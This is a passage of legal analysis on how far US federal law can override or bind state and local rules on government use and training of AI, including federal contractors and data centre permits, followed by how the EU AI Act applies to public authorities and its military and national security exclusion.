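The state would reply that "regulating" means controlling what other people do. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1993, in a case about the clean-up of Boston Harbor. Federal labour law prevents states from regulating many labour disputes, but the Court let a Massachusetts agency insist on a particular union agreement for its own construction project, because the agency was acting as a customer. But a state cannot use its purchasing power to regulate. In 1986 the Court had stopped Wisconsin from refusing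 to buy from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law, because the aim was to punish them. By this distinction, a rule that Vermont's police may not use face recognition is not regulation, but a rule that Vermont will buy nothing from any developer that trains very large models might be.

### Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League

The best precedent for the states is *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004), a case about telephone and internet service. In 1996 Congress barred state and local laws that prohibited "any entity" from providing telecommunications. Missouri then prohibited its cities from providing most telecommunications services. Several cities and city-owned utilities argued that "any entity" included cities, so federal law overrode the state's ban. The Supreme Court rejected their argument 8–1.

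The Court's main reason was that preemption would have produced strange results. When federal law cancels a state's restrictions on a private company, the company can go into business with its own money. A city freed from the same restrictions still needs legal authority and a budget, and both come from the state. The effect of the federal law would therefore have depended on how each state had limited its cities. It would have freed a city whose state had expressly forbidden it to sell telephone service, but not one whose state had never given it that power. A state that once let its cities enter the business might also have been unable to withdraw that permission.

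A moratorium that covered governments' own use of AI would have had the same problems. Vermont's express ban on face recognition would have been unenforceable, but the legislature could have achieved nearly the same result by refusing to fund the software. A state that let its police try the technology could not later have passed a law to stop them. Congress is unlikely to have wanted police forces to answer to their own legislatures on every subject except AI.

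*Nixon* also relied on a clear statement rule from *Gregory v. Ashcroft* (1991), another Missouri case. The state's constitution required judges to retire at 70, and some of them sued under the federal law against age discrimination. The Court held that Congress must make its intention "unmistakably clear" before a statute upsets the usual balance between the states and the federal government, and that the age discrimination law did not clearly cover judges. Deciding who may serve as a judge is a basic part of running a state, and deciding which tools the police may use is similar.

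*Nixon* is an imperfect comparison. The telecommunications law in that case protected a class of sellers, and the question was whether cities belonged to it. The moratorium named no protected class and directly targeted state and local laws, which would have given a software company a better argument than the Missouri cities had. The procurement exception would also have helped the company. Even so, a court would probably have left the Vermont and San Francisco bans in place, because neither the exception nor the general wording plainly takes away a state's control of its own agencies.

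The Senate turned the proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws into a condition on federal money, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove it, so the courts never had to decide whether it could override state bans on state agencies' use of AI.

### Whether Congress could cancel the bans if it said so clearly

If Congress wrote, "No state may prohibit its police from using AI," the law would satisfy *Gregory* but would probably violate the anti-commandeering rule, which bars Congress from ordering states to make or enforce laws.

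The closest precedent is *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018). A 1992 federal law had barred most states from authorising sports betting, and New Jersey wanted to allow it. The federal government argued that Congress had not ordered New Jersey to do anything, only stopped it from passing a law. The Supreme Court held that this made no difference, because Congress may not order a state legislature to pass a law or forbid it to pass one. Congress can still preempt state law, but only by regulating private people and companies, either by forbidding them to do something or by giving them a right to act free of state interference.

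A moratorium on state rules for companies might pass that test, because it could be read as giving AI developers such a right. Opponents could answer that Congress would be telling legislatures not to pass laws, while making no rules of its own. The developers' argument does not extend to rules for state agencies. Vermont's state police are part of the state, so a federal "right" for them to use face recognition would be an order to Vermont's legislature. A software company might claim a right to sell its product, but that would not oblige the police to buy it.

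Congress therefore has less power over a state's decision not to use AI than over almost any other kind of state AI rule.

### The December 2025 order, the March 2026 framework and the bills

On 11 December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The order set up a Justice Department task force to sue states, told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state AI laws, and asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, with some exceptions. The order could not preempt any state law by itself, as Bullock (2025) explained in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*.

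One exception covers state governments' procurement and use of AI. The White House repeated this exception in more detail in the framework it sent Congress in March 2026, saying that federal law should not preempt requirements for a state's own use of AI in services "like law enforcement and public education". The Policing Project's *Unpacking the New Federal AI Policy* concluded that state laws on police AI are "entirely permissible" under the new policy.

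That conclusion is too strong, because the exception in the December order limits only the proposal to Congress. Bullock made this point about child safety laws, another item on the same list. The task force could still challenge those laws, and agencies could still withhold grants over them. The same is true of a face recognition ban. The March framework is a set of nonbinding recommendations.

But the administration would struggle to win such a case. The order suggests the task force argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce too heavily. Bullock considers this argument weak even against rules for companies, because the Supreme Court said in 2023 that state laws generally survive unless they discriminate against other states' businesses. The argument is weaker still against a state's decisions as a customer, since the Court has let states favour their own residents when they buy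 and sell.

The 2026 bills mostly leave governments' own use of AI alone. The Great American AI Act draft would have preempted state laws on developing AI models but not those on use or deployment, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. All the state and city bans above concern use. The July FRONTIER Act's exception for state purchasing and use would also protect these bans, and the three main December bills leave stronger state laws in place.

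The draft could have affected one kind of restriction on a state's own bodies, a limit on developing AI. If California barred its public universities from using more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, that law would specifically regulate development, so the exception for use and deployment would not cover it. California would have to rely on *Nixon* and *Gregory* and would probably win, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or by a state's own institutions" to the exception.

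### Binding a state university to a federal licence or pause

Congress has more power to restrict a state's own AI activities than to override a state's ban on them. It generally cannot force a state to let its agencies use AI, but it can require a state university to get a licence to train AI.

In 1976 the Supreme Court protected states from this kind of law, holding that Congress could not apply the federal minimum wage to their traditional functions, such as police and hospitals. Lower courts then struggled to decide which functions were traditional. In *Garcia v. San Antonio Metropolitan Transit Authority* (1985), the Court abandoned the distinction and overruled the earlier case by five votes to four. San Antonio's public bus company had to follow the same wage law as a private one. The majority thought states should protect themselves mainly through politics, since their voters elect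 Congress.

A university therefore could not escape a training licence by arguing that research is a traditional function of the state. *Reno v. Condon*, the case about drivers' records, further weakens its position. South Carolina complained that its employees would have to learn and apply the federal privacy rules. The Court answered that complying with any regulation takes work, and that this work does not make the regulation an order to govern on Congress's behalf.

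Because the privacy law in *Condon* also covered private resellers, the Court did not decide whether Congress can regulate states alone. In *Murphy* it explained that the anti-commandeering rule does not apply when Congress "evenhandedly regulates an activity in which both States and private actors engage". Training a large model is clearly such an activity. A pause that covered both OpenAI and the University of Texas would be safe under that rule, but a pause that covered only state universities would face a serious challenge. Congress would also have to name state bodies in the text to satisfy *Gregory*, as the earlier draft clause for "public bodies" does.

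Congress cannot make the state run the system. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), two sheriffs challenged a gun law that required local police chiefs to check the backgrounds of people buying handguns until a federal computer system was ready. The Court held by five votes to four that Congress may not make state officers administer a federal programme, even briefly. The dissenters thought Congress should be able to require this kind of help in an emergency, which is when it would be most likely to order an AI training pause.

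Under *Printz*, Congress could order the University of Texas to stop a training run or report it to the Commerce Department. It could not order the Texas state police to check whether the run had stopped, or the Texas education department to license runs at public universities. States can still volunteer to help. For example, the Great American AI Act draft would let state attorneys general choose to receive developers' safety reports, which avoids the limit on federal orders to states.

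### Why police AI is harder for Congress to ban

A deployment ban raises a harder legal question than a training licence if it mainly targets state officials. Suppose Congress wrote, "No state or local police force may use face recognition." Private companies do not run police forces, so this law would regulate states alone in one of their central functions. It is hard to predict whether courts would uphold it. Under *Garcia*, the importance of the function does not matter, but the only laws *Murphy* clearly permits are those that treat states and private actors alike.

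Congress could model a face recognition law on the federal wiretap law of 1968, which forbids everyone to intercept private conversations, defines "person" to include state and local officials, and allows police to intercept conversations with a court order. The new law could forbid anyone to identify a stranger from an image without consent, with an exception for police who have a warrant. *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023), a case on the adoption of Native American children, would help defend such a law because the Supreme Court called a commandeering argument "a heavy lift" when a statute applies on its face to both private and state actors. Congress could also ban companies from selling face recognition to police, but states could still build their own.

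Congress could also use its power to enforce constitutional rights against the states. But the Supreme Court requires such laws to be proportionate to a pattern of violations, so a total ban on face recognition would need strong evidence that police often use it unconstitutionally.

### Conditions on federal money

Congress can often use funding conditions to get states to do what it cannot order them to do. Senator Ed Markey and others have introduced bills several times since 2020 to pause police use of face recognition. The bills would ban federal agencies from using it directly and withhold certain federal funds from state and local police unless their governments passed similar bans.

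The leading case is *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). Congress had told states to raise the drinking age to 21 or lose 5% of their federal highway money. The Supreme Court upheld the condition, saying that such conditions must serve the general welfare, be clear enough for a state to know what it is accepting, relate to the purpose of the money and not require anything unconstitutional. The pressure also must not amount to compulsion, and South Dakota stood to lose less than half of 1% of its budget.

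The Court found compulsion in *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), where Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, unless the state expanded the programme. Chief Justice Roberts called the threat "a gun to the head", as a state could have lost more than 10% of its whole budget.

A funding condition on AI would usually be closer to *Dole*. Congress could require a university to follow federal safety rules before using a federal grant to train a model, because the rules would directly concern what the grant pays for. A threat to withhold a state's Medicaid funding because a state university had trained a model without a licence would be harder to defend.

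The December 2025 order uses the same method to discourage state regulation, but it has an additional weakness because the president is attaching conditions that Congress did not write. The order tells the Commerce Department to withhold broadband money, as far as the law allows, from states with AI laws on its "onerous" list. The money comes from a $42.45 billion programme that Congress created in 2021. Bullock estimated that the order put at risk the more than $21 billion that states had planned to spend on things other than building networks. Agencies must also look for other grants they could withhold.

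Congress's formula for distributing the broadband money doesn't mention AI. According to the order, differing state AI laws threaten broadband construction, a claim Bullock found hard to take seriously. The Transportation Department had similarly tried to require states that took its grants to help enforce immigration law. In November 2025 a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that this requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary and violated the constitutional limits on spending conditions.

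States would find the broadband money harder to recover, because the statute lets courts overturn the department's decisions only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. A claim of compulsion would also be hard to win. Texas's allocation, the largest at about $3.3 billion, is roughly 1% of what the state spends in two years, though the share is larger for a small rural state. The states' better argument is that the executive has no authority to add the condition. Courts sometimes treat that as a separate claim that avoids the strict standard of review.

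The threat to federal funding may work even if the states would win in court. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas AI act in June 2025, Congress was still debating the moratorium. In a statement filed with the act, he wrote that if federal law barred states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell agencies to make sure that federal funding would "not be compromised". A governor's order to stop enforcing a state law raises no commandeering problem, because the state has chosen to stop enforcing it.

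## State rules that reach federal agencies and their contractors

A state can stop its own university from training a model, but Argonne National Laboratory, in Illinois, belongs to the federal Energy Department. If Illinois required a licence for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the department would claim intergovernmental immunity, its constitutional protection from state control. The department's contractors have less protection, and judges disagree about how much.

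### From a bank tax to a two-part test

In 1818 Maryland taxed the notes of the Bank of the United States, which Congress had created. The Supreme Court struck the tax down in *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Chief Justice Marshall wrote that states may not "retard, impede, burden, or in any manner control" the lawful operations of the federal government. He reasoned in part that Maryland's voters could stop their legislature from overtaxing them, but the bank also served people in other states, who had no vote in Maryland.

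A century later, Maryland fined a Post Office employee for driving a mail truck without a state licence. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Court threw out the conviction because a state may not bar federal employees from working until they convince a state official that they are competent. The Court suggested that the driver might still have to obey general traffic rules, such as how to turn at a street corner.

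The Supreme Court once struck down many state laws, including taxes on federal contractors, simply because they raised federal costs. It has since abandoned that approach. *United States v. Washington* (2022) explains that a state law now violates intergovernmental immunity only if it regulates the federal government directly or discriminates against that government or those it deals with. A state may therefore make federal work more expensive through a neutral law.

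That case concerned Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site in Washington State. The state had made it easier for federal contract workers there to claim compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The federal government paid the claims, and between $17 million and $37 million was at stake. The justices unanimously found the law discriminatory because it covered only people working for the United States. Justice Breyer wrote that without a ban on such discrimination, the state could give its residents a windfall that its own voters would not have to pay for.

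Congress can consent to state regulation of federal bodies, but only in clear words. Kentucky lost *Hancock v. Train*, a case about pollution permits, because Congress had not clearly consented.

### Masks and identification for federal officers

In 2025, after large immigration raids, California passed two laws that tested both parts of the rule. One banned masks for law enforcement officers, and the other required officers out of uniform to display their agency and a name or badge number. Bloomberg Law's *ICE Can Wear Masks In State, Judge Rules* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Christina Snyder, a federal judge in Los Angeles, blocked the mask ban for federal officers because the ban did not apply to state police. She let the identification requirement stand because the federal government had not shown that the requirement would interfere with law enforcement.

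In April, three appeals judges wrote in the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. State of California* (2026) that Snyder had "asked the wrong question" about the identification rule. They said that if a state regulates federal officers directly, it does not matter how little the rule interferes with their work or whether state police must follow it too. The judges blocked the rule only while the appeal continued, but they thought the federal government was likely to win.

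The law on masks may be less clear than that opinion suggests. *Can States Prohibit Federal Law Enforcement from Masking on the Job* (2026), an analysis submitted to Vermont's legislature, found that precedent does not clearly forbid or permit mask bans, which five states had passed. The Ninth Circuit itself left room for general rules on conduct "that any ordinary citizen could perform". A state could argue that its AI rules fit this description because companies train models too. But the same argument could be made about driving trucks, which ordinary citizens also do, and the postal driver did not need Maryland's licence.

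### How far the immunity protects contractors

A state can tax a federal contractor and enforce ordinary safety laws against it. It is less clear whether a neutral rule for contractors can interfere with federal work so much that the immunity applies.

In *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), the Supreme Court split on whether the federal government's immunity from state regulation protects its suppliers from neutral rules. North Dakota required out-of-state suppliers to report the alcohol they shipped to military bases and to label each bottle. Justice Stevens and three others thought that the immunity never protects a supplier from a neutral rule, and that any further objection must rest on preemption. Justice Brennan and three others thought that the immunity also bars neutral rules that substantially interfere with federal programmes. Justice Scalia voted to uphold both requirements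 on a separate ground, the constitutional amendment that gives states power over alcohol.

In *Leslie Miller v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not fine a company for building on an air force base without a state contractor's licence, because the licence requirement would give the state a "virtual power of review" over the federal government's choice of builder.

The strongest ruling against state control of contractors is the Ninth Circuit's *The GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022). California had banned private detention centres, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relied almost entirely on them there. The court ruled against the ban by eight votes to three, accepting that states can raise a contractor's costs but holding that they cannot override a federal decision about who does federal work. The majority reasoned that a state licensing requirement for private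 detention centres would plainly fail under *Leslie Miller*, so a complete ban had to fail too.

Chief Judge Mary Murguia replied in dissent that the Supreme Court had just limited the immunity to direct regulation and discrimination, and that the ban regulated only companies. She thought *Leslie Miller* was a preemption case, because the Arkansas licence conflicted with federal purchasing law. In preemption cases, courts usually start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace state health and safety laws. She conceded that the ban substantially interfered with federal operations and might deserve to be struck down, but she did not think an appeals court could extend the immunity to do so.

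The majority answered that the Hanford case was about discrimination, and that the Supreme Court does not normally settle a major dispute in passing. The dissent's reading of the Court's recent wording is more natural. That reading helps states, but *Leslie Miller* remains binding whichever doctrine it belongs to, so a state licence that conflicts with a federal agency's choice of contractor would probably fail under either opinion.

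In *CoreCivic, Inc. v. Governor of New Jersey* (2025), the Third Circuit reached the same result as the *Newsom* majority. New Jersey had banned contracts for immigration detention. Judge Stephanos Bibas wrote for a 2–1 majority that the state had interfered with federal power because it "dislikes some of the federal government's immigration tools" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

States have more room to set standards than to impose bans. After *Newsom*, Washington State gave up its own ban on private detention and instead required a centre run by GEO, a private prison company, to provide clean rooms, nutritious food and safe air. The Ninth Circuit held in *The GEO Group v. Inslee* (2025) that these requirements did not regulate the federal government directly, because they applied to GEO and did not stop ICE from using the centre. GEO's federal contract also required it to follow state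 law, and the strictest standard if state and federal standards conflicted.

The court did not decide whether the rules discriminated. GEO wanted a comparison with state prisons, which faced lighter requirements. The judges thought the right comparison was with places such as private mental health facilities, where people are also held without being punished for a crime, and sent the case back for that comparison. GEO then petitioned the Supreme Court, whose docket for *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Bob Ferguson* (2026) lists the petition in July 2026.

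A related case concerns whether GEO must pay Washington's minimum wage to detainees who work. Washington mainly argues that its wage law has never applied to the federal government but has always applied to private companies, including federal contractors (State of Washington, 2026). The Supreme Court asked for the federal government's view in May (Spezzamonte, 2026). A ruling in either case could show how much a state may regulate an AI company's federal work.

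### A state training licence and a federal laboratory

The federally staffed National Energy Technology Laboratory has sites in Pennsylvania, West Virginia and Oregon. Under *Johnson* and *Hancock*, none of those states could require the laboratory to get a state training licence unless Congress clearly consented. This would be true even if every company in the state needed the same licence, or if the state had good evidence that the training run was dangerous.

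The result is almost as certain for Argonne, even though a private contractor operates it. Besides *Leslie Miller*, the contractor could cite *Goodyear Atomic v. Miller* (1988), about a government-owned, privately run nuclear plant in Ohio. The Supreme Court said that such a plant is protected from direct state regulation when it does federal work. Ohio could require extra compensation for an injured worker there only because Congress had allowed state compensation laws to apply on federal premises.

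It is debatable whether Illinois could impose a milder rule, such as requiring everyone who trains a large model to protect the weights from theft. That rule would leave the Energy Department free to choose its contractor and its project, as Washington's rules left ICE free to use the detention centre. But GEO owned that centre, while the department owns Argonne and its computers, so Argonne has a better claim to immunity under *Goodyear Atomic* than GEO had.

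A state can stop its own public bodies from contracting with the federal government. Illinois forbids its counties from housing immigration detainees for the federal government, and a federal appeals court upheld that law in *McHenry County v. Raoul* (2022) because it regulated only state and local bodies. By the same reasoning, California could probably stop the University of California from taking another contract to run Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, although the university's independence under the state constitution might prevent this. California could not require a company that replaced the university to obtain a state licence for AI training.

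### State frontier laws and a military supplier

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 315 was awaiting the governor's signature when the Future of Privacy Forum compared the three. Under all three, large developers must publish a safety framework, and developers must report serious safety incidents. California allows 15 days to report, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Fines can reach $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeated violations in the other two states. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership information, and Illinois requires outside audits.

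Suppose one of these developers trains a separate model for the Defense Department. It is settled that a state cannot fine the department for how it uses the model, and SB 53 does not try to, because it excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. It is also settled that the contract does not free the company from its duties for the models it sells to everyone else.

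It is less clear what the company owes the state for the military model. *North Dakota* is a good precedent for the states because all nine justices accepted the rule that suppliers must report what they ship to bases, and the frontier laws mostly require reports. The cost of writing the reports would not matter, even if the company charged it to the army.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle. SB 53 requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model, and handing a model to the army seems to count as deployment. A public report on a classified model could reveal what the army can do. The law avoids much of this problem by letting developers redact information to protect national security and by not applying where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a federal contract. The Defense Department could therefore override a reporting duty by writing secrecy into its contract.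 ICE's contract with GEO, by contrast, had strengthened the state's position.

A company could challenge an audit requirement more easily than a reporting requirement. An Illinois auditor would need access to the model, but the Defense Department decides who may see classified work. If the state fined the company until it let the auditor in, the state would be putting pressure on that federal decision, and the company could rely on *Newsom*. A fine for filing ownership information late would probably be valid, but an order to stop building the army's model until the company filed would look much more like the Arkansas licence.

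A state would almost certainly lose in court if it imposed extra duties only on AI companies that work for the military. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit rejected a similar measure, a King County, Washington, order meant to stop companies at a local airport from servicing deportation flights. The order singled out the federal government's contractors and would have forced ICE to leave the airport or use government planes.

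### New York's data centre pause

States can also slow AI training by refusing permits for the buildings it needs. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed an order on 14 July 2026 that pauses state environmental permits for data centres needing 50 megawatts or more. Fortune (2026) described it as a one-year moratorium. Projects whose applications the state had already found complete may continue, and the order does not affect local permits, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026). In May, data centres with a combined demand of nearly 12 gigawatts were waiting to join the state's grid.

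The legislature had passed a stricter bill in June that would pause permits for sites above 20 megawatts for one year, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. The bill had not yet reached Hochul's desk on 2 December, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

Neither measure pauses AI training. If each advanced chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling, a site just under 50 megawatts can run about 25,000 chips. At the speed assumed earlier for Argonne's Solstice computer, those chips would pass 10²⁶ operations in about 51 days. A site just under 20 megawatts would take about four months. Existing data centres can also keep training models of any size.

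New York's power to enforce its pause could be challenged at federal sites. In 2025 the Energy Department listed Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, among 16 places where companies might build AI data centres. A computer for Brookhaven's own scientists would probably be exempt from the pause, because the order excludes sites used mainly for research. It also exempts Empire AI, the state's research consortium, by name. If New York exempted Empire AI but not a comparable federal research centre, it would be discriminating against the federal government.

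A federal data centre for other purposes, such as military intelligence, would not qualify for the research exclusion. Under settled law, New York cannot stop the federal government from building one merely by declaring a pause. But Congress has allowed states to require air permits for federal facilities, and large data centres may need these permits for their backup diesel generators.

New York could argue that a federal applicant must therefore wait like any other applicant. The federal government would reply that Congress consented only to pollution control, and that New York paused permits partly because of electricity bills and strain on the grid. The Hanford ruling supports a narrow reading of Congress's consent. New York's best answer is that its review also covers air quality. A court could rule for either side, though the president could avoid the dispute by exempting the site under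 the Clean Air Act.

The legal status of federal land matters most when a private company builds on it. Some federal sites are enclaves, where the state gave up its general authority and Congress makes the law. State laws that predate the transfer of authority usually remain in force there, but later ones do not apply unless Congress allows them. In 1940 the Supreme Court applied a New York safety law to a contractor building a post office in New York City because the law was older than the federal government's authority over the site. A state pause enacted in 2026 would not apply in most existing enclaves unless Congress allowed it.

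On most other federal land, states can regulate private companies unless federal law prevents it. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that California could require a state permit for a mine in a national forest. But the majority distinguished environmental rules, which limit the damage a project may do, from land use rules, which decide whether the project may exist. A company that leased such land for a commercial data centre could argue that New York's pause is a land use rule, because the company couldn't get a permit during the pause however little it polluted. If the company were building the centre for the army's own use, it could also claim immunity under *Leslie Miller*.

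States may also be able to slow federal projects by regulating electric utilities. A federal statute bars agencies from buying electricity in a way that conflicts with state law on utility service, though courts have read it narrowly. If a state told its utilities not to connect any new large data centre, a federal site that depended on the public grid might have to wait for power even if it needed no state permit. Hochul's order sets up a working group on grid connections but does not pause them.

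## How the EU AI Act binds public authorities

The European Union has much more power over its members' public bodies than New York has over federal agencies, which need a state permit only if Congress consents. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states and prevails over conflicting national law. The EU can also make national governments enforce the Act, whereas the anti-commandeering rule bars the US federal government from making states enforce federal law. Each member state must appoint authorities to supervise AI systems, including those that its own ministries and police forces use.

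### Public bodies as providers and deployers

Most of the Act's duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. Both definitions cover any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body", so a court does not have to infer that public authorities are included. If a law said only "person", an American court would presume that it excluded the government.

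A benefits office that buys software to assess claims is a deployer. If it commissions the software and runs it under its own name, it is also the provider, because supplying a system for one's own use counts as putting it into service. An office that builds its own tools therefore has more duties than one that buys them. The same rules apply to the EU's own institutions and agencies.

### Social scoring and other banned practices

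The Act, like the later Texas rule, bans AI social scores that lead to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting. The Commission's 2021 proposal would have applied this ban only to public authorities, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The final version covers companies too.

A tax office may still use AI to choose which returns to audit, because the ban does not affect lawful assessments made for a specific purpose. Fraud scores are harder to classify. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that counted foreign nationality against parents claiming childcare benefit, and wrongly made thousands of families repay large sums. A court might well call that unjustified treatment, but the authority could answer that it was assessing benefit claims with data about the claimants.

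Several other bans apply to public bodies. Police may not use AI to predict that somebody will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits, though this leaves room for systems that support a human assessment of verifiable facts. State schools and public employers may not use AI to detect the emotions of pupils or staff, except for medical or safety reasons. Nobody may use AI to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras.

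The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans took effect on 2 December 2026. Police may still generate abuse material to investigate crime if national law allows it.

### Live face recognition by police

The Act's most detailed ban is on police identifying people from a distance as they pass a camera in a publicly accessible place. Police may do this only to find missing people or specific victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in serious crimes. The crime must be listed in the Act and carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

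Before police in Antwerp can search the central station's cameras for a kidnapped child, Belgium must have passed a law that allows such searches. A member state that never passes one keeps the ban complete. The police must also have assessed the system's effects on fundamental rights and registered it in an EU database, under provisions reproduced in *Article 5*, a page from the law firm Mishcon de Reya. They then need permission from a judge or an independent authority for each search. In an emergency they can start searching first but must ask for permission within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the results.

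The police must report each use to the data protection authority and to the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act nationally. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone, such as an arrest, based only on a face match.

The EU ban on live facial recognition leaves more gaps than San Francisco's ban, which has no exception for finding kidnapped children. The EU ban covers only law enforcement, so whether a city could scan faces at a swimming pool to keep out banned visitors would depend only on data protection law. It also applies only in publicly accessible places, which do not include prisons or border checkpoints. Police may search recorded footage under lighter rules, but they cannot avoid the ban by adding a short delay to a live feed.

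Ireland and Denmark are not bound by the ban on live face recognition. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the EU based three of the bans on its power over data protection where they apply to law enforcement, and all the others on its power over the internal market. Ireland and Denmark have opt-outs from much EU law on policing and from the data protection rules that go with it.

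### Duties for high-risk systems

The Act permits most public-sector AI but classifies many systems as high-risk, including those used for benefits, education, policing, asylum and the courts. Any deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, have trained staff oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Public bodies must also carry out an impact assessment and register the system.

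Before first using the system, a benefits office has to write down how and how often it will use the system, which groups of people will be affected, and what harm the system could do to their rights. The office must also explain who will oversee the system and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It sends the results to the market surveillance authority but does not need its approval. Under the 2026 amendments, the office can reuse parts of the assessment it already makes under data protection law.

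A private company that provides a public service has the same duty to assess the system, so a government cannot avoid the assessment by hiring a contractor to run its job centres. Systems that help operate critical infrastructure, such as the water supply, are exempt.

Public authorities must register their use of a high-risk system in the EU database, and they may not use one that its provider has failed to register. Anyone can search most of the database, but entries on policing, asylum and border control, where a system can lead to an arrest or a deportation, go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see.

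These duties resemble the US Office of Management and Budget's rules for "high-impact" AI, but they bind agencies more firmly because no minister can waive them and only the EU's legislature can change the Act.

### The exclusion for military, defence and national security purposes

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers companies as well as governments, so a contractor is exempt when it analyses intercepted calls for an intelligence service or builds a targeting system for an army.

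The exclusion rests on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security "the sole responsibility of each Member State". For military systems, the European Parliament and Council added that international law is more suitable than the Act for regulating lethal force.

The Commission first proposed excluding only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", according to *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), a paper from the civil society group ECNL. National governments widened the exclusion to cover national security during the negotiations. The Council of Europe's AI convention has a similar exemption.

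A government cannot remove an activity from EU law merely by saying that it protects national security. The leading case is *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), brought by a French digital rights group of that name. French law required telephone and internet companies to store data on when, where and with whom all their customers communicated. It also let the government make companies run algorithms on this data to detect signs of terrorism. France and other governments argued that Article 4(2) put such measures outside EU law.

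The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed. It accepted that each country decides how to protect its security, but held that this aim alone does not exempt a measure from EU law. EU privacy law applied because France had imposed duties on private companies. If a state's agencies intercepted communications without imposing duties on companies, national law and the European Convention on Human Rights would govern them.

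The Court still allowed governments to order companies to store everyone's data for a limited time if the country faced a serious and genuine threat to national security that was present or foreseeable, and if a court or independent body could review the order. In 2021 France's highest administrative court found that the threat of terrorism met this test and let most of the storage continue.

Plixavra Vogiatzoglou argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that the Act's exclusion conflicts with this ruling by exempting private companies that the Court would have kept under EU law. She considers the Court's case law part of the EU's primary law, which ranks above the Act.

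That argument probably goes too far. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court was interpreting privacy laws that, unlike the AI Act, did not expressly exempt private companies. The ruling also does not oblige the EU to regulate everything it has the power to regulate. The Court is more likely to accept the exclusion but read "exclusively" and "national security" narrowly. Even if the exclusion is valid, the ruling means that data protection law still applies when a security service makes private companies hand over personal data for an exempt AI system.

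### A system that police and an intelligence service both use

If a company sells the same face recognition system to a country's police and to its domestic intelligence service, the company must make the system comply with the Act, because it is not exclusively for national security. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, covers this situation. The police have all the duties of a deployer, but the intelligence service has none of them when it uses the system for national security.

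The intelligence service could therefore scan faces at Antwerp's central station without the permission that the police would need. It might then tell the police that it had found somebody they were looking for. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines law enforcement to include work done on behalf of the police, so the search would need a judge's permission if the police had asked for it. If the service had been looking for a suspected terrorist for its own purposes, the exclusion would probably apply, even if the police later made an arrest. Outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the police had asked for the search.

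Whether the Act applies depends more on the purpose of each use than on which agency is involved. France's domestic intelligence service, for example, also investigates terrorist crimes with police powers, so some of its uses of AI can be exempt while others are subject to the Act. If an agency lends the police a system built purely for national security, even temporarily, the police's use of it falls under the Act.

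Terrorism is both a crime and a threat to national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* the Court said threats to national security differ from ordinary crime in nature and seriousness. Vogiatzoglou points out that a company can hardly apply this test when it designs a product, since it does not know what threats its customers will face.

She expects companies that supply both kinds of customer to need two versions of a system, one that complies with the Act and one that does not. But a company could sell the compliant version to both, which would often be cheaper. If so, the exclusion would free intelligence services from duties as users more than it would change the products they buy.

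### Fines on public bodies

A company that uses AI for a banned practice can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides whether and to what extent fines apply to public bodies. The 2026 amendments also mention warnings and other non-monetary measures.

European privacy law also lets governments choose whether to fine public authorities, and the results have varied widely. Germany generally does not fine its authorities. The Netherlands fined its tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for how it used data on the nationality of parents who claimed childcare benefit. That year Sweden fined its police 2.5 million kronor, about €250,000, because officers had unlawfully used Clearview AI, an American face recognition service.

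A regulator that cannot fine a public body can still order it to stop using a system. Data protection authorities, or bodies that meet the same standards of independence, supervise the high-risk systems that police and asylum offices use. The EU's treaties require data protection authorities to be independent, so a minister cannot lawfully dismiss their leaders for ruling against the police. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the leaders of most American regulators lack this protection.

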